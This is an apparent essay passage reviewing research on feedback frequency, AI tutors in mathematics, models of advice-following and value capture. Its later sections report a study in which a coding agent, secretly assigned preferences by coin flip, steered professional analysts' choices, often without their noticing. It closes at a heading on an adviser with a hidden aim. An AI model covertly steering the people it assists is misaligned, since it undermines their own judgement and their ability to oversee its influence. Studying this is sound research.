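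The guidance hypothesis attributes this to reliance on feedback. Feedback guides a learner to the right movement, but a learner who gets it after every attempt may never learn to notice her own errors. Because the feedback has become part of the task she is practising, she faces a different task without it. In *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite summarise the prediction that feedback helps when learners use it to reduce error and harms when they rely on it.

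Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the idea for the US Army, whose soldiers may have to shoot in dust and smoke without seeing whether they hit anything. In one experiment, 72 students tried to move a slide along an 84-centimetre track in exactly 1,000 milliseconds, reversing direction twice on the way. Some saw their time plotted on a graph after every attempt. Others saw the graph only after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts, so they got the same information later.

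During 140 practice attempts, the students who saw the graph every time had an average error of 22 milliseconds, compared with 52 for those who waited 15 attempts to see it. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. Two days later the order had reversed, and the students who had waited longest for the graph were the most accurate. Schmidt and Shapiro suspect that waiting made students practise judging their own timing. Those who had received frequent feedback drifted away from the target, apparently without noticing.

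A second experiment was less favourable to the hypothesis. Students who got feedback on every third attempt did not do significantly better two days later than students who got it on every attempt. Some earlier experiments had found a large advantage for infrequent feedback, but they had fixed the number of times people received feedback and varied the number of attempts. Someone who got feedback on a tenth of their attempts therefore practised ten times as much as someone who got it on all of them.

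Textbooks came to present the benefit of infrequent feedback as a basic principle, but the evidence for it now looks thin. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of reducing feedback at any point, and no significant reversal of the effect between practice and later tests. They also judged the studies far too small to detect much. A preregistered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, put the advantage of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.47). In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people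 who learned an arm movement with constant sound feedback retained it better than people who had the sound half the time.

Frequent feedback may sometimes create dependence, but we shouldn't assume that it does. A milder result is that learners lose their advantage when the feedback stops. *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, a review of research on singers and other voice learners, describes a group that trained for ten weeks with a live visual display of their voices. They did better than the control group during training, but performed about the same once the display was gone.

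### Points for drinking water

A field trial of computed points had a similar result. Lieder and colleagues (2024), in *Gamification of Behavior Change*, built a chatbot to help people form the habit of drinking water at a set moment each day, such as the first bite of lunch. They calculated the points with the method Lieder and Griffiths had used in the flight game.

Here the state is the strength of the habit, *s*, from 0 to 1. Its starting value is the share of days in the previous week on which the person drank the water. Each success raises *s* to *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*), and each miss lowers it to 0.9*s*. In the program's model, drinking takes less effort as the habit grows, and the user gains a health benefit when *s* passes 0.9. The points are 13 times the change in long-run value, or 13(1 − *s*) for a success, rounded to a whole number.

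Someone who had managed two days out of seven would therefore earn 9 points for a success on the first day and lose 4 for a miss. The person earns fewer points for each success as the habit gets stronger, because they have less left to gain.

About 130 people used one of three versions for 21 days. One version gave points, reminders and encouraging messages, and another gave only the reminders and messages. The third only asked each day whether the person had drunk the water. People with points reported success on an average of 14.7 days, compared with 11.6 in each of the other groups.

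The researchers then stopped the points and followed everyone until day 40. All three groups reported drinking the water on about 5 days a week, up from 1.8 before the trial. The group that had received points did no better than the others, and their scores on a habit-strength questionnaire were no different.

This is weak evidence that the benefit disappeared. Fewer than 30 people per group provided complete data, and the small differences that remained favoured the points. The follow-up question also allowed answers only from 0 to 6 days, and the average was already above 5, so a group that was doing better could score only slightly higher.

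Part of the three-day lead during the trial may not have been real, because users earned points by telling the chatbot that they had drunk the water, and nobody checked. If some users falsely said yes to earn points, that part of the lead would have vanished when the points stopped.

Three weeks was also too short for most people to form what the program's own model counts as a habit before the points stopped. Starting from two days a week, a user needs 19 successes in a row to bring *s* above 0.9, but the average user with points managed fewer than 15 in the whole period. A longer trial might show a lasting benefit, or it might show that people quit as soon as the points end.

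### A chatbot in the mathematics class

Two of the researchers behind the kitchen game also worked on a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared two chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-4. One worked much like ChatGPT. The other was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, and teachers supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes.

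In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with one of the chatbots or with only their books and notes, and then they took an exam without any help. The exam problems were very similar to the practice problems. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores, which the table converts to a scale of 100. The chatbot figures are adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.

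| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. With the hints, practice scores more than doubled, but students did no better on the exam than those who had only books. The margin of error allows for an exam gain of up to about 7 per cent or a loss of up to about 9 per cent, so the improvement in practice was almost entirely temporary.

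The researchers conclude that the harm came mainly from students asking the plain chatbot for solutions instead of working them out. Another possible cause is that the chatbot taught students mistakes, since it was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answers to the practice problems. But students who used it did not do clearly worse on the exam problems whose practice versions it most often got wrong.

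The two chatbots differed in the information they had and in what they would reveal, so the trial can't show how much of the protection came from the hints. Students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A school that relied on student surveys would therefore have seen no problem with either version.

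### Ten minutes of answers

Correct answers can also do harm. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 in two experiments, and answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, in the third. The experiments tested answers and assistance, so they provide no direct evidence about graded feedback.

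Half or slightly more of the participants could use a chatbot while they worked on the problems. It already had the solution to each one, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

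| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by asking the chatbot. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. The second experiment instead used a short test that everyone took beforehand without help, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

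The evidence on giving up is less consistent. The difference in skipped problems was significant in the first fraction experiment and in the reading experiment, but not in the second fraction experiment (p = 0.24), which was the largest. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. They also think that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas could be right, but the experiments measured only whether people skipped problems, and someone who has practised less may also skip a problem because she finds it harder.

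Annoyance at losing the chatbot could also play a part. In the second and third experiments, the control group also lost material shown beside the problems, but it was only worked examples they had already seen or general test-taking tips. Few people would miss these as much as a chatbot that could answer every problem.

In the second experiment, participants with AI reported how they had used it:

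| Use of the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |

People chose how to use the chatbot, so this experiment does not establish that hints are safe and answers are harmful, although the school trial also suggests this. Those who ignored the chatbot solved 89 per cent of the later problems, compared with 77 per cent in the control group, even though both had worked without AI. Ignoring the chatbot is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so they were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups had similar scores on the test beforehand, but it consisted of three easy problems and could not have revealed much difference between them.

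Both groups in the fraction experiments also saw the correct solution whenever they got a problem wrong. People who copied the chatbot's answers made few mistakes and so saw few corrections, while people without it had to try each problem themselves and saw where they had gone wrong. The control group therefore received simple feedback more often than the group with AI, which may be one reason it did better at the end.

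### A more hopeful count

When Deming wrote about AI in January 2026, he expected it to harm learning. By November he had read more than 75 studies, most of them randomised trials, and had become more optimistic. He classed 49 of 75 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or showing no effect, and 10 as negative. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at 14 studies that had published their plans in advance. Nine of these were positive, nearly the same share as in the full set.

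Deming finds that AI does harm when it thinks or writes for students, but that it can be an excellent tutor, critic or source of feedback for those who have done their own thinking first. That fits the school trial and the fraction experiments, but a count of this kind can't show how large the benefits are or how long they last. It also combines feedback with tutoring and other forms of help. For example, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports gains of 17 per cent with ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems and about 2 per cent without help, among 274 people. Evidently a full solution can teach someone who studies it, although it can also let them get the answer without learning.

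Hints aren't always better than answers either, since they taught less than direct explanations in one of the trials described earlier. An explanation given after a learner attempts the problem may teach more than a hint, even if an answer on demand teaches less.

Illingworth and Austin (2026) write in *AI Changes the Learner. But Do We Know How?* that no study has yet shown that AI durably changes a learner's judgement. Sam Illingworth had warned, based on interviews with 22 professionals in healthcare and the military, that AI changes how people think. Tina Austin, who studies AI and learning at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the interviews had no control group and no measurements over time. The same objection applies to promises that AI will make people think better.

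Whether the claim is right depends on what counts as judgement. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by André Barcaui in which coursework with AI had a lasting negative effect on undergraduates, but that trial measured how much knowledge they retained. The tutored players in the web game kept their planning strategy for 24 hours, which is a change in how they made decisions but hardly a durable one. Go professionals have made better opening moves for years, and choosing a move in an unaided match is certainly judgement. But they have kept training with engines between matches, so nobody knows how well they would play after a year without engines.

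### What people received and when they were tested

The results look less contradictory when sorted by the kind of help. In the table, "ahead", "level" and "behind" describe how people who had the help did after it ended, compared with people who didn't have it.

| Help | Experiment | Delay before the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each move | Tower of Hanoi | Minutes | Probably ahead |
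| Penalty and hint about planning | Web game | 24 hours | Ahead |
| Points for each day's behaviour | Water-drinking chatbot | 1 to 3 weeks | Level, on weak evidence |
| Hints | School mathematics | Same session | Level |
| Answers on request | School mathematics | Same session | Behind |
| Answers on request | Fractions and reading | None | Behind |

People ended up behind when they could get the answer without attempting the problem, but level or ahead when they had to act or work out the answer themselves. This is the best reason to expect graded feedback to be safer than finished answers, because a grade comes only after the person has made a choice.

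The comparison groups are a reason not to expect too much from a verdict on each step. Tower of Hanoi players without grades could learn only from the puzzle, so almost any useful information could have put the graded players ahead. The mathematics students without a chatbot had a textbook and their notes, and a verdict on each step might teach them no more than those did.

The delay before testing also differed between the experiments. Both experiments in which answers did harm tested people within the session, when they might still have been irritated or tired. Schmidt and Shapiro's students performed similarly after ten minutes but clearly differently after two days, so an immediate test can miss a lasting effect. It can also pick up one that fades by the next day. To find out whether the harm lasts, a researcher could give one group answers, another hints and a third only verdicts on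 the same fraction problems, then test all three a week later.

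## How can an outside verdict override a person's own experience?

A beginner has good reason to trust a machine's verdict because she has little else to go on. It is harder to explain why people keep following a verdict after their own results contradict it. This is partly because "adopting the machine's evaluation" can mean three different things.

Suppose a woman wants to wake up rested, and her watch gives every night a sleep score. She likes to run at nine in the evening, and the watch gives those nights low scores. So she stops running in the evening, for one of these reasons:

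- She treats the score as *evidence*. She concludes that late runs leave her more tired than she had noticed.
- She lets the score *push* her. She still believes that late runs do her good, but she doesn't want to see a red number in the morning.
- She makes the score her *goal*. If lying still for ten hours earned a 95, she would do it and wake up groggy.

Her behaviour is the same in all three cases, but two tests would tell them apart.

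| What the score is to her | She learns that it has nothing to do with feeling rested | The scores are off, but she can switch them back on |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | She runs in the evening again | She still avoids late runs, because she still believes they tire her |
| Push | She may still avoid the red number | She runs again and leaves the scores off |
| Goal | She still avoids late runs | She switches the scores back on |

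The four models fitted to the Tower of Hanoi players could not separate the feedback's value as evidence from its direct influence on choices. Experiments on learning from advice can better separate the two, because a researcher can give people a false verdict and observe how they choose as contrary results accumulate. Most of these experiments gave tips or instructions before the choice, so they suggest how a machine's grades might work but don't test them directly.

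### A tip that outlasted the evidence

In *The Neural Basis of Following Advice* (Biele, Rieskamp and colleagues, 2011), 21 people each chose 168 times between four decks of cards that produced gains and losses. Before starting, each person received a form on which an earlier player had marked the deck to choose. Participants knew that the advisers earned more if the people they advised did well.

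Two of the decks were equally good and the other two were equally bad, so every recommended deck had an equivalent. People chose the recommended deck 41.5 per cent of the time and its equivalent 21.5 per cent of the time, and the preference lasted to the end.

A simple learner would not behave like this. After each result, such a learner updates the estimated value q of the chosen deck:

q ← q + α(r − q)

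Here r is the result and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.2, the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards each new result. Advice could raise the starting value of q, but experience would then gradually erase that advantage.

Biele and colleagues found that a different model explained the choices better. It adds a constant bonus b to every result from the recommended deck:

q ← q + α(r + b − q)

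A win from that deck then counts for more than the same win from the matching deck, and a loss counts for less. Brain scans fitted this idea, showing stronger reward signals in two regions after people had followed the advice. Biele and colleagues conclude that following advice is rewarding in itself. But the participants chose when to follow it, so the scans may partly reflect other differences between the times they did and the times they didn't.

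By the second half, the five people who had received bad advice were choosing the good decks nearly as often as the others, but five people are too few to show how fully they had recovered.

### Changed learning or changed choice?

Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, told people falsely that a certain symbol was the most or the least likely to pay off. The instructions continued to drive choices despite experience to the contrary. In the model that fitted best, people exaggerate the results that agree with the instruction and play down those that don't. This is a form of confirmation bias. For a symbol that people believe to be good, we can write it as:

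- after a better result than expected: q ← q + α·m·(r − q)
- after a worse result than expected: q ← q + (α/n)·(r − q)

The numbers m and n are 1 for an unbiased learner and larger for a biased one. The main rival explanation was that people learn the true values, but the instruction overrides those values when they choose.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence for the rival explanation. They analysed data from 103 people who learned about three pairs of Japanese characters over 240 choices. During the instructions, one character appeared for five seconds with the message that it had the best chance of being correct, but it was actually the worse of its pair.

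By the study's estimates, a typical person chose the better character in that pair about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in an equally difficult pair with no false message. People improved slowly, but in a later test without feedback, a typical person still preferred the praised character to an equally poor one about 83 per cent of the time.

The best-fitting model leaves learning unchanged and adds a fixed amount ρ when the person chooses, so she compares q + ρ for the praised character with q for the other. This is the push from the sleep example, and here it came from a single sentence seen before the task began. A push can therefore outlast its source if people remember the verdict. Switching off a machine's grades separates push from belief only when the old verdicts no longer apply, as in a puzzle with new positions.

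The two teams' results conflict, and neither settles the question. Tardiff and colleagues paid everyone 20 dollars regardless of performance, so participants lost no money by following a false instruction. Participants may also reasonably have assumed that the experimenter knew which character was best.

### Twenty mornings at the wrong river

Suppose an angler catches 6 fish every morning at a lake. An app rates the river higher, so she expects 10 fish there. The lake then closes for twenty mornings, and she catches 4 fish at the river each time. Her learning rate is 0.2. Where she goes when the lake reopens depends on how we model her learning.

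| Effect of the app's verdict | River's value after 5 mornings | After 20 mornings | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It raises her first expectation and does nothing else | 5.97 | 4.07 | Lake |
| It also adds a bonus of 3 to every result at the river | 7.98 | 7.03 | River |
| It also makes disappointing results count a fifth as much | 8.89 | 6.65 | River |
| It also adds 3 when she chooses | 5.97, plus 3 | 4.07, plus 3 | River |

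If the app affects only her first expectation, five mornings are enough to make the lake look better. If she discounts disappointing results, she still believes the verdict after all twenty mornings but would stop believing it after 27. With the bonus, she never stops believing it, because a catch of 4 always feels like 7.

A bonus of 1 would have done no lasting harm, since the river's value would have settled at 5. A wrong verdict lasts only if the bonus is larger than the real difference between the options, here 2 fish. Simulations by Biele and colleagues are consistent with this. A learner with a bonus usually earned more than one whose first expectation alone had changed, even when half the advice was bad. The exception was when the bonus was large and the task was hard, meaning that the options differed little.

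In the last row, the angler knows the lake has more fish and goes to the river anyway. We could detect this by asking her how many fish she expects. The bonus is harder to detect, because she may count four fish correctly but enjoy them more at a spot the app recommends. In that respect, the bonus is close to making the verdict a goal.

Wrong criticism can be harder to correct than wrong praise. Suppose a newcomer has never fished at the river or the lake, and the app tells her to expect 4 fish at the river and, wrongly, only 2 at the lake. She goes to the river, catches 4 and has no reason to try the lake. The app changed only her first expectation, but the error can last for ever because she never collects the evidence against it.

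### Learning from what somebody else chose

Machine feedback is usually repeated, whereas Biele and colleagues studied a single tip. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020) studied a different, repeated signal in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*. People chose between two symbols and saw their own wins and losses. Between their own choices, they saw which symbol another player had picked, but not whether it had won. The other player was actually a computer program that picked the better symbol either 80 or 20 per cent of the time.

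The researchers compared three ways in which these choices might influence people. In *decision biasing*, seeing somebody choose a symbol tilts the learner's next choice but leaves her estimate of its value alone. In *model-based imitation*, she infers what the other player values, as in inverse reinforcement learning, and leans towards it when she chooses. In *value shaping*, seeing the choice raises her own estimate of the symbol's value:

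Q ← Q + αᵢ(1 − Q)

The imitation rate αᵢ sets how much the other player's choice of a symbol raises its value to the learner. If αᵢ is 0.2, a symbol the learner values at 0.5 rises to 0.6 after the other player chooses it, as if the learner had won a small prize.

Value shaping fitted the data best when the other player was skilled. Decision biasing could not reproduce how the influence carried over from one private choice to the next, and model-based imitation reproduced it less closely than value shaping did. When the other player was unskilled, a model in which people ignored that player fitted best. Value shaping also fitted best in data from another 302 people who did a different version of the task.

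Najar and colleagues call value shaping equivalent to the outcome bonus, but a single signal has a shorter-lived effect under value shaping. One observed choice raises the value once, and later results gradually erase the increase, whereas the bonus is added again with every result. Value shaping can also keep the value too high if a machine keeps repeating a wrong verdict.

"Value" is ambiguous here too. *On the origin of the reward function* objects that people may just have concluded that the chosen symbol was more likely to pay money. If so, they used the other player's choice as evidence, and what they wanted did not change.

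Najar and colleagues propose that people worked out whom to ignore by trusting the other player more whenever that player chose what they already thought best. This works for somebody who has learned something from her own results, but a beginner with the wrong idea would come to trust a source that shared her mistake. In the data from the 302 people, the gap in skill between good and poor players was smaller, and people imitated the good players more only if they could see the players' intelligence scores.

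### Feedback from a source that lies half the time

*Disinformation elicits learning biases* reports two experiments in which feedback came after the choice. People chose between pairs of slot machines, one of which paid off 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. They learned the result of each choice only from one of several computer programs, and were told how often each program was truthful. In the main experiment, with 204 people, a three-star program was always truthful, a two-star program 75 per cent of the time, and a one-star program half the time.

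The one-star program reports a win half the time whether or not the machine has paid off. Its reports therefore contain no information, and people should ignore them.

Participants learned most from the truthful program, but they were also about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after the one-star program reported a win than after it reported a loss. This made their choices less accurate, even though their bonus pay depended on the real results.

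These results don't establish that people follow sources they know to be useless. Participants had passed a quiz on how often each program lied, but nobody had told them that lying half the time makes a report worthless, and "right half the time" can sound like a reason to give it some weight. The effect was also absent in the earlier experiment, where 104 people dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three and so may have had more attention for ignoring uninformative reports.

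People learned from the good news that the two unreliable programs gave them, but showed no clear sign of learning from the bad news. Part of this pattern could come from a habit of repeating choices regardless of feedback. If the pattern holds for grades, an unreliable grader's "good move" would entrench a mistake more than its "bad move" would discourage a sound choice.

These participants had hardly any experience of their own to override, since the programs controlled nearly all the information about their results. A student whose only sign of progress is a machine's mark is in a similar position. Tardiff and colleagues' participants saw real outcomes for every choice and still followed a false instruction, so their behaviour is better evidence that an outside verdict can override experience.

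### Preferring the adviser that doesn't change its mind

People also judge a source by how it behaves, and this can mislead them. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022), 587 people tried to collect points from ten boxes. Each box had its own average payoff, and people had 70 choices to find the good ones. They first played three rounds alone. In three more rounds, most of them saw which box an algorithm recommended, while a control group continued without help.

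The algorithm gave each box a score of μ + φσ, where μ is the box's estimated average, σ is the uncertainty about that estimate, and φ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. An unopened box had an estimate of 50 and an uncertainty of 10. If somebody opened it and found 60 points, the estimate rose to 55 and the uncertainty fell to about 7.

| Version | φ | Score of the box that gave 60 | Score of an unopened box | Next recommendation |
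|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 0.4 | 57.8 | 54 | Same box |
| Balanced | 1.4 | 64.9 | 64 | Same box |
| Explorative | 3.3 | 78.3 | 83 | New box |

People without advice averaged 58.9 points per choice, compared with 60.4 for those with the exploitative version, 60.8 with the balanced version and 60.0 with the explorative version. The explorative version's advantage over no advice could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

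Participants' choices agreed with the exploitative version on about 57 of 70 occasions, with the balanced version on 54 and with the explorative version on only 35. Agreement does not always mean that a person followed the advice, because an algorithm that keeps recommending the best box so far will often match what the person would have picked anyway. To account for this, Bao and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each person's choices. They conclude that people were more willing to follow an algorithm that explored less than they did, and that similarity to their own style did not make them more willing.

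They suggest that people mistook consistency for expertise. Consistency was a poor guide to skill here, because the exploitative and explorative versions both averaged about 61 points when they played alone in simulations. People may therefore trust a machine that gives steady verdicts more than an equally good one that revises its verdicts as it learns.

### When the score becomes the goal

In all these experiments, the score or advice was supposed to help people reach a goal, usually earning money. *Cultural Incentive Learning* describes a study that comes closer to showing a change in the goal itself. Children aged three to five did not work harder for a plastic disc until they had seen other children receive one. They may have come to want the disc for its own sake, or they may have guessed that it was useful for something.

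The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes how this happens to adults. In value capture, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number, and that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life. In Nguyen's opening example, two people on a European holiday with friends refuse to go to the opera because it won't add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

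A person can be captured by a metric without noticing. An academic may sincerely say that she values understanding but judge every article she writes by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture because the citation count has replaced the academic's way of telling whether she is living up to her value, while the value she professes has stayed the same.

Nguyen's argument that capture does harm runs roughly as follows:

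1. People's lives go better when their values suit their own temperament and circumstances.
2. They find such values by living with one for a while, noticing whether they are engaged or miserable, and adjusting it.
3. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so an individual can't adjust them.
4. A captured person takes over such a measure as it stands and stops adjusting.
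5. She is therefore likely to end up with values that suit her less well.

Rock climbing illustrates the first two steps. Nguyen first tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then started looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as possible, and was happy. Someone else might have thrived on trying to advance up the scale.

Because of the third step, a better metric won't solve the problem. A university can compare thousands of applicants by their average grades only because a grade leaves out most of what a teacher knows about a student. Written comments could address each student's own aims, but a university couldn't easily use them to rank thousands of applicants.

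Nguyen's evidence that capture happens comes mainly from research by sociologists and anthropologists. When a magazine began to rank American law schools, many students stopped asking what kind of legal education they wanted and tried to get into the highest-ranked school. Employers care about the rankings too, so some of these students were only responding to incentives. The United Nations' Human Development Index is clearer evidence of capture, because governments became keen to raise their position in it even though no concrete reward depended on the ranking.

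One objection is that people often choose a score because it helps them. They buy a step counter, for example, because they want to walk more and know they won't do it unprompted. If it works, they have overcome a weakness of will, and it seems odd to call this a loss of control.

Nguyen accepts that value capture is a trade-off that may sometimes be worth making, and he doesn't count using a score as a tool as capture. Someone who follows her step count for a few months and drops it if she doesn't feel better is still relying on her own judgement. But consenting to a standard measure doesn't make it fit the person who adopts it. Nguyen compares adopting one to accepting a software licence, where the only choice is to accept or reject all the terms.

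This reply works against the claim that consent makes capture harmless, but it doesn't show how often people who knowingly adopt a score are later captured by it. Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a tracker for their health and years later had forgotten about everything except the numbers, but we can't tell from such stories how common this is.

The third premise may also be weaker for AI systems than for rankings. A program can grade each person by different standards, and the to-do list program described earlier lets users enter the value of their own goals. But users still have to put those goals into numbers and notice when the numbers no longer fit. The woman with the watch could check this by asking herself every few months whether she wakes up rested. If she has come to answer that question by looking at her sleep score, though, she won't be able to tell when the score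 is wrong for her.

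## What do people do when the machine's view is wrong or arbitrary?

Most of the evidence on this question concerns advice, not feedback. A wrong grade comes too late to change the choice it refers to, but it can affect the next choice of the same kind, perhaps almost as much as advice would. Experiments on advice show how readily people adopt a machine's view, but they may overstate how far people would follow a grade.

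### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) studied 50 professionals who estimate cause and effect from data. Each analysed records from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advice service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. They worked with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the company that also ran the study.

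The analysis involved five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
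| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, which the participants did not know. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, explains that the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

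On the first four decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it. On the final recommendation, the effect was only 17 points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069).

The agent could also affect the recommendation indirectly, by persuading the analyst to accept a particular measure of productivity. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 5 per cent but makes farms spend more, so yield per unit of cost rises by only 2 per cent. Without further persuasion, an analyst who has accepted the second measure will recommend ending the service because the gain is below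 the board's target.

Herdagdelen and colleagues found signs of this. Using only the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions, they could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The difference is about ten people, and the analysis was exploratory, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Did the agent change minds or fill a gap?

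In 77 per cent of decisions, KIberblick reports, the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position, and the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. In 39 per cent of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The figure of 86 per cent therefore doesn't mean that analysts gave up their own opinions that often.

The best evidence that the agent overrode people's judgement comes from cases in which they already had a view. They switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, and 53 points less often, or about 7 per cent of the time, when it agreed. The difference is highly significant, but the 60 per cent probably rests on only about two dozen decisions, because participants seldom spoke first and the coin made the agent disagree about half the time.

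Participants later remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer.

These last figures are weaker evidence of hidden influence than they look. An analyst asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for using that measure, and "the agent suggested it" isn't one. Each option also has only a few standard arguments, so an analyst working alone might have used some of the same ones. Counting how often analysts without the agent used those arguments would show how much of the 77 per cent is borrowing, although the nearly identical wording is hard to explain otherwise.

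The study has other limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. The study used only one task, with artificial data. The participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. IT之家 reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent, but 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

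### The agent also prevented mistakes

Working with the agent also had a large benefit. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The coin flips decided only what the agent argued for, and all 50 participants in the trial had the agent, so the random assignment doesn't support this comparison. Unless the people who worked without the agent were also chosen at random, some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups, though these are unlikely to explain all 49 points. A cooperative would probably prefer a sound analysis with an arbitrary choice of measure to one with a serious error in the code.

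In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise often chose to finish less so that they could break up the task and check the agent's work. Everyone had the agent, so all of them may still have done better than they would have alone.

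### Is it a distortion to follow a good argument?

On the four analytical decisions, both options were defensible, so the agent didn't lead anybody into a mistake. An analyst with no opinion who accepts a good argument is treating it as evidence, which is normally sensible. But she would probably have accepted the opposite argument if the coin had landed the other way, so her choice depended mainly on which argument she happened to hear.

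Chance also affects these decisions when no agent is involved. An analyst may compare changes over time because her first employer always did it that way. We can call the agent's influence a distortion only if we know it replaced something better, and in many of these decisions there seems to have been little to replace.

The objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. How to compare farms is mostly a technical question, but what to measure depends on what the cooperative wants. Yield per hectare matters most to members who are short of land, and yield per unit of cost to those short of money. Weighting farms by production makes large farms count for more than small ones. The board could answer these questions if the analyst noticed they were open and asked. If she takes the agent's answer instead, the recommendation may serve a goal that nobody at the cooperative chose.

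In ordinary use, no coin flip sets the agent's preferences, and this makes the problem worse. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. Suppose two analysts work separately with agents that have the same leanings, and each follows the agent on 86 per cent of the decisions. They will match on all four analytical decisions about a third of the time, compared with one time in 16 if both chose by coin toss. A board that saw both reports might take the match as independent confirmation. Professional Go players also began to play more alike after they started training with the same engines, but they can at least test a shared opening by playing it.

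Turner suggests telling the agent to state such choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. He also wants to know how his conclusions would change under the alternatives. Four decisions with two options each give 16 versions of the analysis, which an agent can produce quickly. If 15 of them favour extending the service, it hardly matters which one the analyst preferred. If the versions are evenly split, the board needs to know before it decides.

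### An adviser with a hidden aim

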